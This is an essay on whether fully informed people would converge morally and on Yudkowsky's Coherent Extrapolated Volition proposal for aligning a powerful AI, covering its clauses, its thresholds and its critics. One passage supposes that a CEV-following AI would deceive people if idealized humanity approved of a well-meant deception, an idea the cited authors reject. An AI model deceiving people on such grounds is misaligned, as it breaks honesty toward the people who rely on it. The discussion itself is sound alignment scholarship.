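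Giving people more information may not be a neutral method, as an example from Carlsmith suggests. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could call the novel brainwashing, while his later self would call it an insight. If we let the person decide which influences count, we must choose whether to consult him before or after he reads the novel. Consulting a fully idealized version of him is circular, because we need a method of idealization to find out what that version would choose.

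Some methods are still better than others. Most people would reject one that involved hitting them on the head, and all the plausible methods may give the same answer to many questions. But "what informed people would think" is definite only where those methods agree.

### Small differences at the extremes

Carlsmith's other argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile". Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong specification of worthwhile happiness could create a future that has lost most of its value. The idea is that two goals may recommend the same things among familiar options but very different things when someone searches a vast range of options for the best one. Carlsmith points out that this argument, as usually stated, also applies to differences between people. For example, Yudkowsky thinks a future of endlessly repeated bliss would be worthless,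 but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it.

He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but farther on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people developed them all to fit the same familiar cases. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering, are alike in many ways, but at the extreme the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second wants an empty one.

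Carlsmith calls robust human convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", though he doesn't claim it is false. He also says that the fragility argument needs a much better account of when and why similar goals diverge, and he expects that a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer.

The argument matters most when someone has enormous power to rearrange the world, which Bob and Sally do not. They could agree about abortion, theft and most of what people now argue about, and still want incompatible things done with a galaxy.

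### Why present agreement may not last

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group concerned with the long-term future, argues that people's present agreement is weak evidence that they share ultimate values. People with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would see little value in it.

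Conformity also makes people look more alike than they are. People with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade. Over time, the pressure can change what they believe. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice, but the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

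Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so how close their views are now tells us little about how close they would be after much more. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, even if they will be far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology could make people's moral views diverge much further, because people might alter their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different outlooks. The evolutionary argument would not help by then, since it applies only to people who still have ordinary human brains.

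Forethought is similarly cautious about moral progress. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have moved in the same broad direction in many countries, but that could be because liberal societies happened to become powerful, because industrial economies reward liberal values, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these explanations implies that reflection would lead people to keep moving in that direction.

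The comparison with walkers is a good warning against reading too much into present agreement, but it assumes that reflection is at least partly random. If reflection mostly removes mistakes, people may be more like walkers heading for the same landmark from different sides. The essay's standard for agreement is also very high, since people would have to want nearly the same ideal future. Two classical utilitarians could fail to meet it by disagreeing about which experiences are best. People could fall well short of that standard and still settle most of their current moral disputes.

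### The case for partial agreement

The case for convergence is strongest for disagreements that rest on false beliefs. Forethought accepts that many disputes are of this kind. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence should lead them to agree. The same is true of disagreements that rest on errors in reasoning, if people recognize the errors as soon as someone points them out.

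Religious disagreements should shrink too, since a believer and an atheist can't both be right about God, and full information would correct whichever of them is mistaken. That may not remove all of their moral disagreement, because a person can lose a belief and keep the values that came from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to explain away moral disagreement. Self-interest makes people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do, and prejudice and lack of imagination distort judgment. Some disagreements are only apparent. For example, one society may accept polygamy and another reject it because their conditions differ, even though both apply the same principle. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a fairly short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

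Yudkowsky made a similar point about how disputes look centuries later. He said Archimedes no doubt thought Syracuse had hugely important philosophical differences with the Romans attacking it, and asked whether Roko could name any of them without looking them up. This is a good reason to be modest about which of our disputes are deep, but people can forget a disagreement without resolving it.

Some anti-realists also expect partial convergence. They observe that reflection often leads people to conclusions they could have defended to their former selves, and that careful thinkers seem to win over careless ones more often than the reverse. Certain rules are also useful to almost any society, so one devoted to paperclips and one devoted to staples would probably both forbid theft. I find this fairly persuasive for basic rules of cooperation, but much less so for what to value once cooperation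 is secure.

### What observation can show

Nobody has observed a fully informed person, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers look for disagreements that mistakes don't seem to explain, then argue about whether a mistake they overlooked could explain them.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried this with the Hopi, a Native American people, in a study published in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found differences between the basic moral attitudes of the Hopi and those of white Americans, and concluded that differences in non-moral beliefs could not explain them. Fieldwork like this studies convictions people actually live by, but Brandt had to rule out every relevant difference in belief, including beliefs people never think to mention. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later published a critique of the study.

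John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used a difference within one country, drawing on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett (1996). Certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed this to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to even minor insults. Many of the region's early European settlers were descended from herders in places such as Scotland, and a herder with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

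Doris and Plakias argued that this disagreement could well survive ideal conditions, because it doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts. They may be right, but hidden factual differences are hard to exclude. A southerner might believe that a man who lets an insult pass will soon be robbed or bullied, and a northerner might not. The history could also undermine their conclusion, because someone who learns that his sense of honour began as a way to protect cattle might stop endorsing it. Doris and his colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative, and critics add that few people on either side have tried to work their views into a coherent system.

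Some writers consider disagreements among philosophers more telling because philosophers have tried to learn the relevant arguments. Utilitarians and Kantians know each other's arguments well and still disagree about what makes an act right. Surveys such as the 2020 PhilPapers survey record how many philosophers hold each position, but not why they hold it. Philosophers aren't fully informed either, and they met the arguments in different orders. If Nora's case is at all realistic, some of them may disagree because of what they read first.

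Experiments could test the role of factual beliefs more directly. Researchers could take people who disagree about the death penalty, give a random half of them good evidence on whether it deters murder, and compare the moral views of the two halves. If the informed supporters and opponents ended up closer together than the uninformed ones, their disagreement must have rested partly on beliefs about deterrence. If they didn't, they might disagree about ultimate values, but they might also distrust the evidence, hold some other false belief, or need more time to change their minds. An experiment of this kind also corrects only one belief at a time, whereas the hypothesis is about correcting all of them.

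More data would not fully settle the matter, because philosophers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Many think emotion distorts moral judgment, for example, while others think it helps people notice what matters. Depending on who is right, calming two angry people would either improve their judgment or deprive them of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that until philosophers agree on a list of such mistakes, any confident estimate of how much disagreement would remain without them may be premature.

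## Coherent extrapolated volition and people who still differ

Someone building a very powerful AI can't wait for philosophers to work out how much moral disagreement would remain after ideal reflection. Four years before he wrote about Bob and Sally, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should get around this problem by working out what people would want under better conditions and acting on the wishes they share. The document describes what he wanted such an AI to do, but not how to build it.

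His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, since he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Most wishes depend on more than one missing fact, so Yudkowsky lists several ways of improving on people before asking what they want.

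### The clauses and Bob's errors

The AI works out what people would want if they "knew more". Knowing more would correct Bob's false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of. It would also correct his belief that God forbids abortion, if accurate knowledge of the universe counts against that belief.

Coherent extrapolated volition is also based on what people would want if they "thought faster", a phrase Yudkowsky uses to include thinking better. He imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Bob's confusion about consciousness is partly this kind of problem, because he could have all the facts and still not have found the argument that would change his definition of a person.

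A third clause asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Bob similarly rejects the way his religious upbringing influences his judgment. Yudkowsky adds that people's wishes should also determine how the AI extrapolates them, so Bob could ask it to leave that influence out.

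The last improvement, "had grown up farther together", doesn't correspond to any of Bob's four errors. The AI models people talking to and influencing each other, so Bob and Sally would hear each other's arguments. This may do more than the other improvements to bring people into agreement, but it is harder to call it a correction, since people who grow up together also pick up each other's prejudices. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolated people may judge some social influences not worth including.

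Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating people's volitions would help produce agreement, partly because hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, reinforce each other. But he accepted that the AI might find nothing that humanity could be said to want, and he said that it must not force an answer by changing the question.

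### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong in extrapolation:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B immediately, so the distance is short. At long distance the wish would make no sense to him.
- **Spread** is unpredictability. For example, the AI may be able to say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
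- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, yet complain if he didn't.

All three give the AI less reason to act on a wish, especially when the wish is for the AI to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Ruling out one narrow set of futures should take less agreement than steering everyone into one, because it leaves most other futures open.

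This works better as a rule about how many futures remain open than as a rule about acting and preventing, because almost any action prevents something. Curing a disease, for example, could count as either.

Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

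### One hundred people and three questions

Suppose the AI extrapolates 100 people to decide whether to deflect an asteroid that would kill everyone. Ninety-seven say yes, and three say no because they think an empty world would contain less suffering. The AI deflects the asteroid, because although strong opposition makes the AI less likely to act, three people are unlikely to outweigh 97 who badly want to live. Yudkowsky gives no exact threshold, but he suggests that agreement among roughly 78% to 82% of people might be enough for emergency help.

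Next, the AI asks whether it should alter everyone's brain so that nobody can feel jealousy. Sixty people say yes and 40 say no, and all of them have settled views. The AI doesn't do it, because this is one specific change to everybody and a large minority firmly opposes it. But if a private group were about to release a drug with the same effect, those 40 objections might be enough for the AI to stop the release.

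The third question is whether humanity should give up bodies and live as software. The AI can't get a stable count, because people's answers depend on which arguments they hear first, as with Nora and the surgeon. In some runs of the extrapolation 80 people say yes, and in others only 25 do. The AI leaves the options open and waits for people to decide for themselves. If the counts were this unstable on nearly every question, Yudkowsky would want the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely.

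Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's later version of the proposal, makes a similar distinction. If people all want to avoid being killed by a paperclip maximizer but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the AI reports that they don't even agree about being killed, the programmers have probably chosen a silly method of extrapolation.

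The 40 objectors may not keep this protection. Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. He intended CEV only as a first step, in which the extrapolated people could choose its replacement. He feared that if even this choice required compromise, they could never remove that requirement, so he wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the whole process.

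Yudkowsky also worried that if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He considered this a real possibility and thought the project might need a "Last Judge", a person who would review the result and could only approve it or stop it.

### Arguing for a value without imposing it

Yudkowsky stated the moral principle behind CEV in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He wrote that if you hold a value that a supermajority of humankind would not find compelling even if fully informed, you may argue and fight for it yourself, but you may not build an AI that enforces it on everyone else.

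Sebastian Hagen, another commenter, couldn't see the difference, because he considered building a superintelligent AI one way of fighting for your values. He asked whether Yudkowsky was allowing people to fight only as long as they weren't too effective. In a sense he was, and for a decent reason. If you argue with people or campaign against them, they can answer you, vote against you or ignore you, and you may find out that you were wrong. If an AI enforces your values, they lose those options and you lose that chance to find out you were wrong.

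The principle is hardest to accept when the supermajority wants something terrible. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of extrapolated people would happily allow the enslavement of artificial minds. It proposes a check in which the AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors and lets them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes if they had the power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

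The justification is that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can't complain when someone does it to them. That seems fair, but it gives the contributors' morality a special role. Under a pure supermajority principle, the contributors could argue with the 90% or refuse to build the AI, but could not remove parts of other people's values.

### Syracuse and Rome

Roko said he would probably extrapolate the volition of only a thousand to a million people, all with outlooks on life fairly similar to his own. Yudkowsky had described CEV as his attempt not to be a jerk, but Roko thought that giving religious fundamentalists equal weight would itself be jerk-like. He expected the process to mix values he liked with values he hated and to give his own very little weight.

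Yudkowsky replied, "Then you are far too confident in your own wisdom." He argued that a good plan for building AI should have turned out well even if Archimedes had carried it out in Syracuse. Archimedes cared so much about his city's differences with Rome that he might have thought humanity's fate depended on which side the AI extrapolated. On a scale of a billion years, we may not be much wiser than he was.

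Roko answered that including the Romans wouldn't have made much difference. He thought Archimedes would have done better to choose a few thousand people he considered wise than to include everyone then alive. He added that people who build AI carefully are already selected for intelligence and caution.

This is a reasonable reply if extrapolation works very well. Archimedes and his friends would then have outgrown their errors, and leaving out the Romans would have done little harm. But Archimedes would also have gained little by excluding them. If extrapolation works less well, the choice of whom to include matters more, and choosing only like-minded people is risky because they may share a blind spot. Ancient Greek cities kept slaves, for example. A few thousand respected Syracusans might not have seen much wrong with that, but the slaves would have, and extrapolating everyone would have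 included them.

The Archimedes argument is a good reason not to choose whose values to extrapolate by how much they agree with you, but it is a weaker defence of including all humans and only humans. One commenter wanted a plan that would also have worked for prehistoric apes. Yudkowsky said that apes were outside his moral frame and that extrapolating them would give different results. So he excludes minds whose values differ too much from his own, and he and Roko disagree about whether any humans are that different.

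### Who chooses the procedure

Roko also asked how they could settle their dispute about whom to include. They couldn't appeal to human agreement, since they were two humans disagreeing about it. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Yudkowsky defended extrapolating everyone's volition with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side can usefully tell the other to adopt its values. The best advice each could expect the other to follow is to extrapolate everyone's volition. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle it by experiment. People may find it easier to accept a procedure before they know what it will decide.

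The comparison is limited because both scientists think there is one correct mass, whereas two people with different moralities may each expect the procedure to go against them. They may also disagree about what a fair procedure is. A commenter on the Arbital page imagined several people with such disagreements. One wants equal weight for everyone now alive, another wants to include all creatures that the AI could plausibly extrapolate, a rich person wants to weight people by their present influence, and others want to include the dead or future generations. The commenter also doubted that equal weight would prevent conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project.

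Arbital's answer is that "everyone now alive" is a simple place to draw the line and includes everyone who could object. The extrapolated people could still decide to protect animals or consult the dead. These points make the rule a plausible truce, but giving the living equal weight is still a moral position, and someone could reject it without misunderstanding anything.

### Critics who expect disagreement to last

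Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, object to what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would arrive at a single ethics. They think much of AI alignment, including CEV, rests on this idea and so treats disagreements as errors to filter out. In their view, many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think, and societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

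They want AI developers to manage these differences. They think an AI system should identify the setting it is working in and keep learning from feedback, and that communities should be able to adapt it to their own norms. Several overlapping authorities should govern it, so that no single institution decides what counts as appropriate. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, and that under careful versions of CEV, uncertainty about people's wishes is a reason for caution.

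The best reply is that CEV doesn't need the axiom. If people differ as deeply as Leibo and colleagues believe, the AI should find little agreement and do little, perhaps preventing a few disasters and otherwise leaving communities alone. Their own approach also needs some common rules, since it lets communities adapt AI only within "broader societal constraints", and communities will disagree about those constraints as well.

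Their more serious criticism is that people disagree about what counts as better reasoning. Some communities settle questions by experiment, and others defer to scripture or elders. A man who believes scripture should override his own reasoning may not see a faster-thinking version of himself as an improvement. Yudkowsky would let him help decide how the AI extrapolates his volition, but the AI needs some standard of good reasoning before it can work out what he would decide.

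Two papers from 2026 keep more of CEV. *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), presents CEV as a forerunner of its own proposal, that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that what people ask for can differ from what is good for them, since users may prefer flattery to the truth. But they don't assume that human flourishing has one coherent end point, and they want individuals and communities to choose which long-term goals an AI helps them pursue.

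Treating each person's wishes separately is attractive for AI systems that serve many different users. But Yudkowsky was writing about a single system powerful enough to determine the future, which would need a rule for when people's choices conflict. He considered giving everyone their own separate wish, but rejected it as a starting point because no individual could then change the rules for how the wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. People who started with a collective process could still choose an individual one later.

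Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also want AI to follow people's aspirations more than their immediate preferences. They would fix four requirements in advance (competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness) and allow for different values within those limits. They point out that CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, because it is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the deception even then.

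Yudkowsky would probably reply as he did in 2004 to a reader who wanted to build in inalienable rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Fixed rules of honesty and lawfulness carry the same risk, and Kazeev and Phan already have to deal with laws that require false statements. But their requirements have a large practical advantage, because developers can test today's systems for accuracy, while nobody can check an AI's answer against what humanity would want after ideal reflection.

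### Yudkowsky's later view

Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can give it very complicated goals. It advises against trying CEV with the first advanced AI, which should instead carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. CEV might be something that everyone could agree to try with the second.

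In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg that made him even more doubtful. The objection concerns a way of combining people's wishes, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which people bargain and can use their limited influence on what they care about most. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree.

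Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that heaven is worth 1, an empty future 0, and this hell −100. Even if the other 99% would create heaven, an ordinary person's expected value under a randomly chosen dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than an empty future, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not creating the hell.

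Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He wrote that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try it, even with a long time to think.
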